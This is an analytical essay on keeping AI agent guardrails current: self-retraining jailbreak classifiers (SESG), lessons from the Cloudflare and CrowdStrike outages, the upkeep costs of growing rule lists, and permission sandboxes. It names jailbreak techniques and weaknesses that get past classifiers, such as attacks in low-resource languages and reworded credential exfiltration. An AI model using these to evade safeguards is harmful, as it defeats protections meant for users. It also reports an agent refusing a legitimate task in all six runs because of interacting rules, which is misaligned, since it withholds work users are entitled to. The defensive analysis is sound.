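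The researchers updated the classifier only on attacks that the detector had correctly flagged. On live traffic, someone would also have to remove the 3% of ordinary prompts that the detector wrongly flags, or the classifier would learn to block them. After the updates, the classifier scored an F1 of 85% on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts. Under the usual definition of F1, a guard that labeled every prompt in that test unsafe would score 80%.

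### SESG, a guardrail that retrains in production

Since April 2026, the Chinese security company Sangfor has updated its commercial guardrail mainly with SESG, the system described in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. Two of the paper's authors work for Sangfor, and the lead author did the research there as an intern, so the paper's figures are a vendor's figures for its own product. The guardrail is a 1.7-billion-parameter model that labels single requests or single exchanges as harmful or harmless.

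SESG has two triggers. One is a new jailbreak technique, which Sangfor's security staff learn about from customers, internal tests, research papers and forums. They write a description and collect at least 30 examples. The other is a new category of harm in ordinary wording, such as help with illegal gambling. Customers report most of these gaps, but SESG also looks for them with a novelty score. It turns each conversation *x* into a list of numbers *φ(x)* that represents its meaning, finds the ten nearest training examples *x′*, and averages the distances:

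s(x) = (1/10) × Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

Texts with similar meanings have a cosine close to 1, so ordinary traffic scores near zero. SESG keeps a conversation if it scores higher than 99% of the training examples, each scored against the rest of the training set. About 1% of familiar traffic would therefore also pass the threshold, or 10,000 conversations in a million. To account for this, SESG groups the conversations it keeps by meaning and sends a group to a person only if it has at least 30 members.

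Thirty is reasonable for gambling questions but far too many for leaked passwords. The human check slows the loop, but the paper keeps it deliberately because it makes poisoning harder.

Once a person confirms the threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, the models infer rewriting rules from examples of the technique and apply them to plain requests whose labels Sangfor already knows. For example, a harmless question rewritten in archaic Chinese is still harmless, so the guardrail can't simply learn that archaic Chinese is dangerous. For a new category of harm, every harmless example is on the same topic as the harmful ones, which provides legitimate cases that an incident log lacks, such as a request for material that discourages gambling.

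SESG then concentrates the training data on the current model's mistakes. It runs the model eight times on each example and calls the example hard if the model is ever wrong or its average confidence is 80% or less. It keeps all the hard examples and a sample of the easy ones, taking more of the easy ones from whichever side, harmful or harmless, the model handles better. The original model caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests. On role-play jailbreaks, it caught 97% of the attacks but also blocked 67% of the harmless prompts.

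For gambling, this mixture caught 98.9% of harmful requests and blocked 1.5% of harmless ones. Training on the hard examples alone caught 89.9% and blocked 8.8%. The paper's explanation is that the easy examples balanced the two sides and rehearsed what the model already did well. But training on all 4,000 examples worked about as well as the selected mixture, so the main benefit of selection is a smaller training set.

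Each round retrains from the original base model on everything that earlier rounds kept. This costs more than adjusting the latest version, but it preserves old lessons, and Sangfor can discard a bad round without any trace of it in the next. The release test uses F1 on held-out cases, in percent:

| Result | What SESG does |
|---|---|
| Below 90 on the new threat | Writes new training data |
| At least 95 on the new threat, and no older threat down by more than 5 points | Releases the model |
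| Anything else | Adds a round of reinforcement learning and tests again |

After a second failure, a person takes over. The limit on older threats is fairly loose because it compares each version only with the one before. Six releases could each lose 4 points on the same old threat and all pass. Comparing each version with the best earlier score would prevent this without taking more time. In practice, the losses did not accumulate. The score on the first threat was 96.7 after its own round and 96.2 five rounds later. Anthropic's work with Apollo Research on Claude Code's classifier followed a similar cycle. The updated classifier missed slightly more of what it had caught before, but that loss would probably have passed Sangfor's test.

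A normal SESG round takes about 16 hours: 2 for people to confirm the threat and prepare examples, 5 to generate data, 3 to check it and 6 to train. Reinforcement learning adds 8 hours, for a total of 24. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours per threat and could handle three or four a month. Between April and June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 threats. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, because the models that write its examples are also weak in such languages. An attacker who learns this has good reason to switch to a language with little training data.

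The table shows F1 on six of the threats, in the order SESG learned them. "Just before" is the score of the last version not yet trained on that threat.

| Threat | Original model | Just before its own round | After its own round | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 93.6 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 18.8 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 70.1 |
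| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 86.4 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 94.5 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 92.5 |

AdaptiveGuard did well on jailbreaks but never updated itself for either kind of misinformation, because its detector looks for unusual inputs and a false claim about a border looks like an ordinary sentence. On the other four threats it flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples, so the researchers gave it all of SESG's training data regardless of what it had flagged. The comparison comes from a competitor, but it seems generous to AdaptiveGuard, and the explanation for the failure is convincing.

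The second column matters more for planning a defence. Learning five threats raised the score on the sixth only from 58.0 to 68.7. SESG generalises well within a threat, including to published versions of the same jailbreaks that it had not trained on, but it still handles each new threat badly for a period. Faster updates shorten that period but don't remove it. The 16 hours also exclude the time before anyone confirms the threat.

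### When the update does the damage

A written rule can avoid nearly all of this delay. A system such as AIR writes one right after an incident, and an operator could send it to every agent within seconds. Cloudflare and the security company CrowdStrike have released protective updates this way for years, and their own reports describe four times it went badly.

On 2 July 2019, a Cloudflare engineer released a small change to a firewall rule against malicious web requests. Within minutes, it overloaded the processors that handled web traffic worldwide, and the company lost 80% of its traffic. The rule contained a search pattern equivalent to `.*.*=.*`, which means "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". The matching program tried many ways of dividing the text between the first two "anythings". Matching `x=x` took 23 steps, and matching `x=` followed by twenty x's took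 555.

The rule had passed its tests, which checked what it blocked and what it let through but not how much processor time it used. It was also in a trial mode that logs matches without blocking anything, but a rule still has to run to find matches, so trial mode did not limit its processor use. Peng and colleagues' pattern writer rejects any pattern that takes too long on harmless prompts, which would probably have caught this rule.

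Cloudflare released ordinary software in stages, first to its own staff, then to some non-paying customers, then to three trial sites, and finally to everybody. This took hours or days, so the company exempted firewall rules from the process in order to respond quickly to attacks. Graham-Cumming acknowledges that this change was not an emergency, so Cloudflare did not need to take the risk of releasing it quickly.

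Cloudflare's network failed on 18 November 2025 even though no engineer had changed a rule (Cloudflare, 2025). Its bot detector used a list of traits that a program regenerated every five minutes. The list normally had about 60 traits, but a change to database permissions added duplicates that pushed it past the detector's limit of 200, and the software that handled customers' traffic crashed. For a while the program produced good and bad lists in turn, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. Restoring most traffic took about three hours.

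For customers on an older version of the software, every visitor instead got a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots turned away large numbers of real people. A guardrail that updates itself from logs could fail in either way, and this second failure would be harder to notice.

Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 began when the company tried to protect customers from a newly announced flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare was gradually releasing a change that let its firewall inspect larger requests. An internal testing tool couldn't handle them, so engineers turned it off with a kill switch that took effect everywhere in seconds. Nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before, and doing so triggered an error that had been in the code for many years. For about 25 minutes, sites that accounted for 28% of the company's web traffic returned errors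 (Cloudflare, 2025).

CrowdStrike's failure was harder to reverse. Its software runs deep inside Windows to watch for intrusions and receives frequent files describing new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash of 19 July 2024 to one type of description that had 21 fields, while the program supplied only 20. All earlier tests and releases had accepted any value in the last field, so the program never tried to read it. The update that day was the first to require a particular value, which made the program read past the end of its data and crash Windows.

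According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but computers that had already crashed couldn't simply download the correction. Ten days after the release, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again. Customers could run an older version of the main software for safety, but they couldn't do the same with these files.

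An agent's guardrail can block too much, or make the model that applies it so slow that agents stop working. If a company's agents take a million actions a day, a rule that blocks everything for half an hour stops about 21,000 actions. A guardrail is unlikely to crash a computer by misreading a 21st field, and a rule written in prose can't backtrack the way a regular expression can.

### Four release steps and what they cost

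A regression set has to include long and malformed inputs, a time limit, and at least one case for each condition in the rule. Past attacks and ordinary requests alone would not have caught these failures. CrowdStrike now tests a specific value in every field, and it tests every new description instead of relying on the success of earlier ones.

The set needs to be large if false positives matter. To be 95% sure that a rule wrongly blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 legitimate actions, an operator needs to test it on about 3,000 legitimate cases and see none blocked. A rule that wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 would pass that test only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If a model takes two seconds per case and the operator runs 20 at once, the test takes five minutes. In the example at the start, about one leak would occur in that time, so the operator almost never has a good reason to skip the test.

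**A trial without blocking** runs the rule on current work, which may differ from anything in the regression set. At a million actions a day, 3,000 legitimate cases arrive in about four minutes. At 2,000 a day, they take a day and a half. Even on a busy system, a four-minute trial can miss legitimate work that the rule would stop, such as a month-end backup. When nobody is using the attack, a trial of at least a day is therefore better. During an active attack, 240 leaks would occur in that day. Cloudflare's 2019 outage is also a reason to run the trial separately from the agents' real work, with limits on time and computing power.

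**A gradual rollout** limits the damage from faults that both tests miss. Suppose the operator gives the new rule to 1% of agents for the first hour, 10% for the second, 50% for the third, and then all of them. If attacks fall evenly across agents, the delay adds the equivalent of 2.4 hours of full exposure, or about 24 leaks. But if a faulty rule blocks every action for its first half hour, it stops about 210 actions instead of 21,000.

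The order in which systems receive an update also matters. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), which covers the repairs after its two outages in 2025, reports that some updates now reach free customers first and the most critical systems last. This order makes sense when the update is the main danger, but it leaves the most valuable targets exposed the longest when the main danger is the attack. An operator could include a few agents that handle credentials in the first group, provided a person can take over their work if the rule fails.

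Automatic rollback adds no delay of its own, but each release stage has to last long enough for a problem to show. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, describes how Cloudflare does this for software. A program compares measurements such as the error rate over ten minutes with a limit, and restores the old version if the new one does worse than the limit. Cloudflare also replays data from past incidents to find out how quickly the program would have reacted. A batch of replays takes about two hours but doesn't delay releases, because it runs outside the release process.

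A ten-minute test is long enough to reveal a crash but too short to reveal a subtle mistake. In the example, 1% of the agents take about 70 actions in ten minutes. A rule that wrongly blocks 2% of actions would block one or two in that time, too few to distinguish from chance, and about eight in an hour. Even an hour may be too short to reveal a rule that wrongly blocks only one kind of task.

The operator also has to decide what happens when the guardrail fails. Cloudflare now keeps the last configuration that worked. If there isn't one, each product either lets traffic through or stops it, depending on which does less harm. Letting traffic through is better for most websites. It is better to stop an agent that is about to send files outside the company, but one that only reads public pages can probably continue.

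Rollback must not depend on the system that has broken. In 2019, Cloudflare's engineers were slow to turn off the firewall because the tools they needed were behind their own failing network. Similarly, if a company uses agents to run its systems, a faulty guardrail could block the agent trying to remove it. People need another way to remove the guardrail and practice in using it. Cloudflare held a drill with more than 200 staff in April 2026. Even careful repairs carry some risk. Cloudflare (2026) reports that a change meant to replace a manual task with a safer automated one caused another outage in February 2026.

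All four steps take a day or more, which is too long during a serious attack. A temporary rule can limit the damage in the meantime. Suppose the operator releases a narrow rule one hour after the attack begins, and the rule has passed the regression set and stops half of the successful attempts. If a better fix arrives at hour 16, the company has 85 leaks instead of 160. The better fix can then go through a longer trial, because each further hour adds 5 leaks instead of 10.

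Cloudflare kept an emergency route like this after 2019, for active attacks only. That condition can be hard to apply under pressure. In December 2025 the company was responding to an urgent threat, and it released the protective change gradually. The outage came from a different change, which only turned off a testing tool and could have waited.

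## What a growing list of rules costs

An operator who adds a temporary rule in every emergency and a permanent one after every incident soon has a long list. Suppose a company adds 5 rules a week, and each stays useful for 26 weeks before the file, tool or attack it describes disappears. About 5 × 26 = 130 rules are useful at any time. If nobody deletes anything, the list holds 780 rules after three years, and five sixths of them are dead. Once a list is older than the useful life of its rules,

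dead share = 1 − (useful life / age of the list)

If rules are added at a steady rate and each stays useful for six months, half of the list is obsolete after one year and 90% after five. If each rule stayed useful for two years, only a third would be obsolete after three years, but that share would still keep rising.

False positives add up too. Suppose each of 500 rules wrongly blocks 0.01% of legitimate actions. If the rules make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of them blocks a given legitimate action is

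1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If 500 rules each wrongly block 0.01% of actions, and their errors are independent, a million actions a day will produce about 49,000 mistaken blocks, compared with 100 for a single rule. If all 500 rules misfired on the same actions, the total would stay at 100. The total for real rules falls somewhere in between, because several of them may block the same unusual backup.

Only some outdated rules cause false positives. A rule that names a folder that has since been renamed never fires again and only takes up checking time and space, but the old credentials rule keeps blocking harmless copies after the passwords move to a vault. Deleting rules that never fire doesn't reduce false positives, so an operator who wants to reduce them should start with the rules that still fire.

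### Nine years of an ad-blocking list

The best-documented example of a growing rule list is EasyList, the most popular public set of rules for ad blockers. Its network rules block requests to certain web addresses, and its exception rules allow some of those requests. In *Who Filters the Filters*, Snyder, Vastel and Livshits (2018) counted 124,615 rules added over nine years and 52,146 removed. Half of the removed rules had been on the list for more than 3.8 years.

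The researchers visited 10,000 websites every day for 74 days to find out which rules had any effect. Half were the most popular sites, and half were chosen at random from the rest of the top million. An automated browser opened each site's front page and up to three linked pages, and recorded every request without blocking any. The researchers then checked which rules each request would have matched. They left out rules that only hide parts of a page, since these don't affect privacy or security.

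Of the network and exception rules, 90.16% never matched a request, and only 1.83% matched more than 1,000 times. Some rules stopped matching because advertisers moved blocked content to a different domain name, which the researchers saw in 1,612 cases.

The 90% figure probably overstates how much of the list is useless. A rule written for one small website looks useless unless the crawl visits that site. The browser also never logged in, and it ran from Amazon's data centres, which some websites block. The figure is better evidence that most rules do nothing for a typical visitor to large, mostly English-language sites.

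A rule's age was a poor guide to its usefulness. Among rules that matched at all, those added during the study matched 0.65 times a day on average, compared with 6.14 for older ones. One rule from 2010, which looks for `.com/ads/` in an address, matched 748,330 times. Deleting everything older than 26 weeks would have removed the most frequently matched rules on the list. *Filter List Generation for Underserved Regions* (Sjösten, Snyder and colleagues, 2020) partly explains why. Rules that name the address of an individual ad soon stop working because the address keeps changing, so the paper recommends blocking the script that loads the ads.

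Snyder and colleagues then tested two ways of using a shorter list:

| What the browser checks before each request | Rules at the start | Median time per request | Contacts with outside servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full list | 39,132 | 0.30 ms | 322,604 |
| Only rules that had proved useful | 3,259 | 0.10 ms | 340,301 |
| Useful rules first, the rest in the background | 3,259 | 0.20 ms | 338,841 |

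Dropping the unused rules entirely was fastest, but it removed exceptions as well as blocks, so the blocker stopped some requests that the full list would have allowed. An agent's operator could make the same mistake by deleting an exception that nobody has needed lately.

In the background version, the browser sends a request if no rule on the short list blocks it, then checks the request against the remaining rules. Any rule that matches is added to the short list, so it blocks the next such request. Snyder and colleagues report that this cut the average delay by 62.5% and kept more than 99% of the blocking, with 138 unwanted requests getting through. They tested it on the same websites they had used to choose the short list, which favours the method. The browser also contacted outside servers about 5% more often than with the full list, although some of the increase may be due to pages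 changing between visits.

The background check works for ads because one extra ad does little harm. An agent's operator could also check rules about scratch files in the background, but a background check on credentials would find a leak only after it had happened.

### When a program writes the rules

Writing rules by hand used to limit how fast a list could grow. To block ads on one site, a volunteer picks a suspicious request, writes a rule, reloads the page and checks whether ads or other content have disappeared, then repeats this for other requests. *AutoFR* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2023) automates the whole procedure. Its program tries possible rules, scores the results and tries the rules that have scored well more often. The score rises when ads disappear and falls when ordinary images or text disappear with them. If a rule against a whole domain breaks the page, the program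 can try a narrower one against a single server or folder.

The resulting rules blocked 86% of ads, compared with 87% for EasyList, and visibly broke pages about as often. They also blocked 80% of ads on another set of sites. But the program detects only visual damage, so it could miss a payment button that still appears but no longer works. Sjösten and colleagues note that broken pages often lead people to abandon their blockers.

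AutoFR needs about 1.6 minutes per site, so one copy could write rules for 10,000 sites in eleven days. Systems such as AIR and SED write a rule for an agent within moments of an incident, so a list can grow much faster than people can review it. Speed could also help with pruning, because an operator could periodically discard the rules for one tool and regenerate them from stored incidents and legitimate work. The operator would need a reliable test of whether a rule has spoiled an agent's task, which is harder to detect than a picture missing from a web page.

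### A few rules raise most of the alarms

Security companies keep even longer lists. *Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) studied a company that monitors hundreds of clients' networks for break-ins, using about 130,000 rules that it had bought or written. Over nine years the rules raised 62 million alerts. 672 rules, or 0.5%, raised 80% of the alerts, and about 85% of the rules raised none. Some of that 85% could not have raised any, because the rule histories run to 2021 and include rules added after the alert logs end in 2018.

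Analysts considered only 1.2% of the alerts worth investigating, and 583 of the 672 busiest rules never contributed to an investigation. This changes how to read the 4.9% sum above, because if a few rules cause most of the false positives, narrowing those few will help far more than deleting hundreds that produce no alerts.

The company's own rules made up 3% of the total but appeared in 27% of the incidents that analysts confirmed as real. They covered threats specific to its clients, and the people who wrote them heard directly from the analysts who handled the alerts. An agent's operator could similarly expect rules based on its own incidents to have an advantage over a large purchased set.

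Staff rarely deleted a rule unless it was flooding them with alerts. One employee explained that when attackers get a new version of a tool, "you cannot say for certain that an actor wouldn't use the old version". One supplier did occasionally purge its lists, mostly removing rules that named servers and security certificates attackers no longer used. Vermeer and colleagues found that most rules raise no alerts, but they did not measure whether any purge led to missed attacks, so their study doesn't show that deleting these rules is safe.

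The rules that stay need upkeep. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) traced 6,859 rules that search computer logs for signs of an attack. Maintainers had deleted only 9% of them, but had at least once changed what 56% of them detect. For between a quarter and a third of the rules, maintainers alternated between widening a rule to catch more attacks and narrowing it to reduce false positives. A rule may therefore still need work after its first few corrections.

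SpamAssassin can weaken a rule without deleting it, because each rule only adds points to a message's total. Volunteers run the rules over mail they have sorted by hand, and a program uses the results to choose new scores. A rule that no longer separates spam from real mail ends up with a score near zero. The method depends on recent, varied mail, and it gave a high score to the date rule that failed in 2010. An agent guardrail usually has to allow or stop an action, but an operator can still weaken a rule in steps, first by requiring a person's approval instead of blocking the action, then by only logging it.

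### What the rules cost an agent

Checking time depends on what applies the rules. Ordinary code checked EasyList's 39,132 rules in a fraction of a millisecond. If a language model applies 780 prose rules of 50 words each, it must read 39,000 words for every action, 32,500 of them from dead rules. Model providers charge less for text that repeats from one call to the next, but they still charge for it. Rules in the agent's own instructions also take up space that the agent needs for its task. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a study, *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, in which such instruction files raised the cost of running coding agents by more than 20%.

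Loading only the relevant rules, as Dai and Wang do, saves most of this space. But the agent then depends on the system selecting the right rules. For example, a rule about credentials gives no protection if the system files the task under "documentation".

It is less clear that long lists make agents work worse. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code between 0 and 50 rules from public projects and asked it to fix 58 software bugs. It fixed 60.3% with no rules and 66.7% with 50, and they found no significant difference between any two rule counts. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) studied 1,650 sessions and found no significant effect from a configuration file's length, the order of its instructions or contradictions between them.

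These results are reassuring about lists of ordinary length, but none of the studies tested 780 rules. Zhang and colleagues also measured only whether the agent fixed the bug, not whether it obeyed each rule. In a related test, rules picked at random helped as much as rules chosen by experts, so the agent may have worked more carefully just because it had some rules to read. A guardrail has to do more than make an agent careful, since an agent can fix a bug perfectly and still publish a password.

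Session length may affect how well an agent follows its rules more than the number of rules does. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites evidence that agents become less likely to follow their rules as they write more code in one session. A check on each tool call doesn't weaken this way if it runs separately from the agent.

Rules can also interfere with each other. Zhang and colleagues found two rules that each seemed to help alone but did harm together. The evidence is thin, because they tested only 35 tasks and each effect was a difference of one or two tasks. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi saw a clearer case in a personal collection of rules for coding agents. One rule told agents to put off optional work when a deadline was near. During a test of a different rule, about estimating how long jobs take, the agent saw deadlines that looked close and declined the task in all six runs.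 The two rules don't contradict each other as written, so a program that checks rules for opposite decisions would have found nothing wrong.

### When nobody remembers the reason

In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 instructions for coding agents in 1,867 software projects. The number of instructions in a typical file more than tripled over its life. People rarely removed instructions one at a time, and two thirds of the removed instructions disappeared when somebody rewrote most of the file. The file then began growing again, faster than before.

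The longer an instruction had been in a file, the less likely anyone was to delete it, which suggests that obsolescence was not the main reason for deletion. Chakrabarti attributes the pattern to people forgetting why they added an instruction and then being afraid to remove it. Consistent with that explanation, people deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, and only 0.9% of the instructions recorded a reason.

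Without a recorded reason for each rule, it is hard to test whether deleting one is safe. Suppose two rules both stop an agent from publishing credentials. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but removing both lets the agent publish them. To rule out every such combination, a tester would have to try every subset of the list, and a list of *n* rules has 2ⁿ subsets, which is more than a million for 20 rules. A note such as "added after the March leak, same purpose as rule 12" avoids nearly all of that work.

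Chakrabarti had one model maintain a set of instructions over 51 rounds while another model tried to follow them. The first model had to discover some hidden requirements from reports of failures. When it could attach a note to each instruction explaining why it was there, the final set was 1.4% larger than a reference set. Without notes, the final set was 211% larger than the reference and worked no better. In a shorter version of the experiment, notes from unrelated tasks led to sets as small as those with the right notes, but they met fewer of the requirements.

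The benefit was smaller on real files. Chakrabarti took 11 files that people had later rewritten, had a model reconstruct the missing reasons from each project's history, and measured how often an agent's work satisfied the original instructions.

| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111 | 42.1% |
| After people rewrote it | 27 | 37.5% |
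| Pruned by a model without reasons | 105 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with reasons | 92 | 44.2% |

The paper's 17.7% improvement compares the last row with the human rewrites. Compared with leaving the file alone, careful pruning gained only 2.1 points and both careless methods lost more than 4, so poor pruning can be worse than none. Chakrabarti advises keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety instructions from automatic deletion, and I see no good reason to treat guardrails differently.

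### A procedure for retiring rules

If rules stay on a list for a limited time on average, the list stops growing:

eventual size = rules added per week × average weeks before removal

If 5 rules are added each week and each rule stays for an average of one year, the list levels off at 260 rules. Reviewing each rule twice a year then takes 10 reviews a week, compared with 30 for a list of 780.

**Each rule should link to its incident.** The record should include the trajectory, the reason for the rule, any overlapping rules and the version of the model that caused the incident. Maintainers need this information but the agent doesn't, so it stays out of the agent's context.

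The system should record each time a rule fires, and somebody has to check a sample of the blocks because a count doesn't show how many were right. A rule that exists only as text in the agent's instructions leaves no such record, since an agent that obeys it never attempts the forbidden action.

Each rule should have a review date, set earlier for a rule that names a server or folder than for one about the effect of an action. A new model version should also prompt a review. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five old failures with and without the fixes people had added. The newer model finished four of the tasks, and only one failure returned without its fix, when the agent left outdated totals in the documentation. In two of the others, the agent never reached the step the fix was meant to stop, so those replays couldn't show whether the fix was still needed.

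The 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, or 12 cents each. But with only three runs per condition, a failure that happens 30% of the time has about a one in three chance of not appearing. To be 95% sure that a failure now happens less than 5% of the time, an operator needs 59 clean runs, or about $7 at that price. Being equally sure that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs and $350, which is still cheap compared with a leak of working credentials. These replays test for mistakes that the agent makes by itself. If an attacker caused the incident, the operator also has to try new versions of the attack.

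When archiving a rule, the operator should keep its tests and exceptions with it, so that one command restores all of them. Before archiving a batch, the operator should run the regression set with the whole batch switched off. If two rules block the same attack, testing them one at a time would make each look unnecessary, even though one of them is still needed.

Limiting the length of the list is no substitute for this. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi capped the main rule file, but rules moved into other files. Total rule text kept growing until a manual clean-up cut it by 32%, then grew by 27% over the next three weeks.

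### When a silent rule is doing its job

The strongest reason to keep a silent rule is that attackers may have stopped trying because of it. The past rate of attempts then says little about what would happen without the rule. A better comparison is to archive the rule only if

yearly cost of keeping it > chance of an attack once it is gone × harm before someone restores it

Suppose a silent rule costs $20 a year in review time, and that without it an attack would succeed 10 times before somebody noticed and restored the rule. If each success leaks credentials at a cost of $1,000, the rule is worth keeping when the yearly chance of an attack is at least 0.2%. If each success overwrites a scratch file worth $5, the chance must be at least 40%.

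Nobody knows precisely how likely a quiet rule is to fire, but the records show that some do. When Snyder and colleagues moved 35,873 rarely used rules into the background, 186 of them matched something during the next crawl. Vermeer and colleagues examined 50 of the busiest intrusion rules and found that 28% had been quiet until a single event set off many alerts, sometimes thousands in a day. Because they chose from the busiest rules, the 28% doesn't measure how many quiet rules will ever fire.

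Deterrence is also more plausible for some rules than others, because it requires an attacker who has run into the rule or heard about it. A rule written after an agent misread an instruction has no attacker to deter, so a replay can show whether the agent still needs it, but no replay can show what attackers would do without a rule against deliberate theft. If a theft rule isn't firing and runs as ordinary code, it blocks no legitimate work and takes almost no time to run, so the operator can leave it on and spend the review time on rules that interrupt people.

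## Rules about permissions instead of patterns

Most of the rules described so far have to recognise a dangerous action, so each new disguise can require another rule. A permission rule limits what the agent can do, whatever instructions it reads. An example is "no file from this folder leaves the machine". An attacker can't get around this rule by rewording a request, because the system that enforces it never reads the request.

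### The credentials rule as a permission

After the credentials leak, an operator might block any command that copies `settings` to `public`. With a permission rule, the operator could get the same protection by running the agent in a sandbox that leaves out the `settings` folder, so the agent can't open the files to publish them.

| What the agent tries | Rule against the copy command | Sandbox without `settings` |
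|---|---|---|
| The original copy | Stops it | Stops it |
| A compressed archive with an innocent name | Misses it | Stops it |
| A script that copies the files one by one | Misses it | Stops it |
| An upload to a code-sharing site | Misses it | Stops it |
| A password typed into an email | Misses it | Stops it |
| The original copy, after the team renames the folder `config` | Misses it | Misses it |
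| Passwords in a notebook in another folder | Misses it | Misses it |

The sandbox misses the last two because the operator listed what to keep out. If the operator instead lists what the agent may open, such as `src` and `docs`, the renamed folder stays blocked, and so does the notebook unless somebody saved it in one of the listed folders. But the agent can then no longer share the project's settings with a colleague, as the user originally asked, unless somebody first separates the harmless settings from the passwords.

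A sandbox like this doesn't work if the agent needs the passwords, for example to test a program that logs in to a database. The operator then has to control what leaves the machine. They can either block network access except to a few approved destinations, or label all data from the folder and refuse any outgoing call that depends on labelled data. The labels have to carry over to everything derived from that data, because an agent that has read a password can type it into an email without opening the file again.

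### What spammers could not cheaply change

Spammers can easily change a word, so mail providers also began to judge senders. Email originally let anyone write any address in the "From" line. Two later standards let the receiving server check the sender's domain. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* announced requirements for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail limits the rate of bulk mail that fails either check. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, from a company that sells email authentication, reports Google's figures: 65% fewer unauthenticated messages reached Gmail users, a drop of 265 billion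 messages in 2024. Spammers can authenticate their mail too, so the 65% doesn't measure the drop in spam.

Authentication is still useful when spammers adopt it, as eWeek argued, because it lets reputation services track them. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006) describes a provider that calculated a reputation for each authenticated domain and used it to classify incoming mail. In *RepuScore* (2007), Singaraju and Kang proposed that organisations pool their records of senders' past behaviour. A spammer with a bad reputation can buy a new domain, but it has no good history, and a provider can treat unknown senders with caution.

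In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the part of the spam business that was hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010 and had automated browsers visit a sample that covered 98% of them. They then grouped the shops that sold medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software by how similar their pages were, and identified 45 affiliate programs, which run the shops and pay spammers a commission on sales.

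To find out which banks handled the money, the researchers tried to buy goods 120 times with prepaid Visa cards. Banks authorised 76 of these purchases, and for those the card issuer's records showed which bank the shop used. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

Other parts of the business were also concentrated, but spammers could replace them easily. One company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but a new domain could cost less than a dollar, and thousands of firms offered web hosting. A new merchant account, however, took days or weeks to set up, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers. Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for another four months. Many programs changed banks in that time, but only one bank was new to the study. The researchers had not placed an order through every domain, so they calculated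 the 95% by assuming that all shops in a program used the same bank. Their purchases supported this assumption, with two small exceptions.

### What happened when payment was cut off

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 affiliate programs for two years. During that time, Visa tightened its rules, and owners of copied brands began to report the merchant accounts used by the programs' shops. One large software maker targeted every program that sold pirated software and reported each new account as it appeared. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all the affiliate programs selling software had closed.

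The purchase records show a less complete success. After an account disappeared, McCoy and colleagues checked how the program handled their next order.

| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Different bank | 46% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced programs to change banks. A merchant that leaves a bank can lose the revenue the bank kept as security against risk, which is sometimes more than $1 million. Among software programs, purchases stopped after 38% of the accounts that drew complaints, compared with 18% of the others, but the 38% is only 6 of 16 accounts.

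The sellers also adapted. Two programs that sold software dropped the complaining company's products, so it no longer had grounds to complain and they kept their banks. Pharmacies disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. Banks had coded nearly 90% of these transactions correctly in 2010, but by the last two months of the study, nearly 70% carried the wrong code. Some pharmacies demanded photo identification to keep out investigators, which also drove away real customers. One spammer reported that only about 10% of orders now went through. Park (2016) found in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* that cutting off payments also limited services that attack websites for a fee.

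A thief who wants an agent's credentials has to receive them somewhere, just as a spammer has to receive money. But the thief can create a new email address or web page for free, so a list of forbidden destinations would fail as quickly as a list of forbidden domains. A list of approved destinations would be harder to get around, as payment is for spammers, because the thief would have to take over an account that the company already trusts.

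### How much of a policy code can enforce

Code can enforce a permission only if somebody has stated it precisely. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and found that 61% gave the agent no safety rules. Another 24% gave only goals such as refusing "anything unsafe", without explaining what was unsafe.

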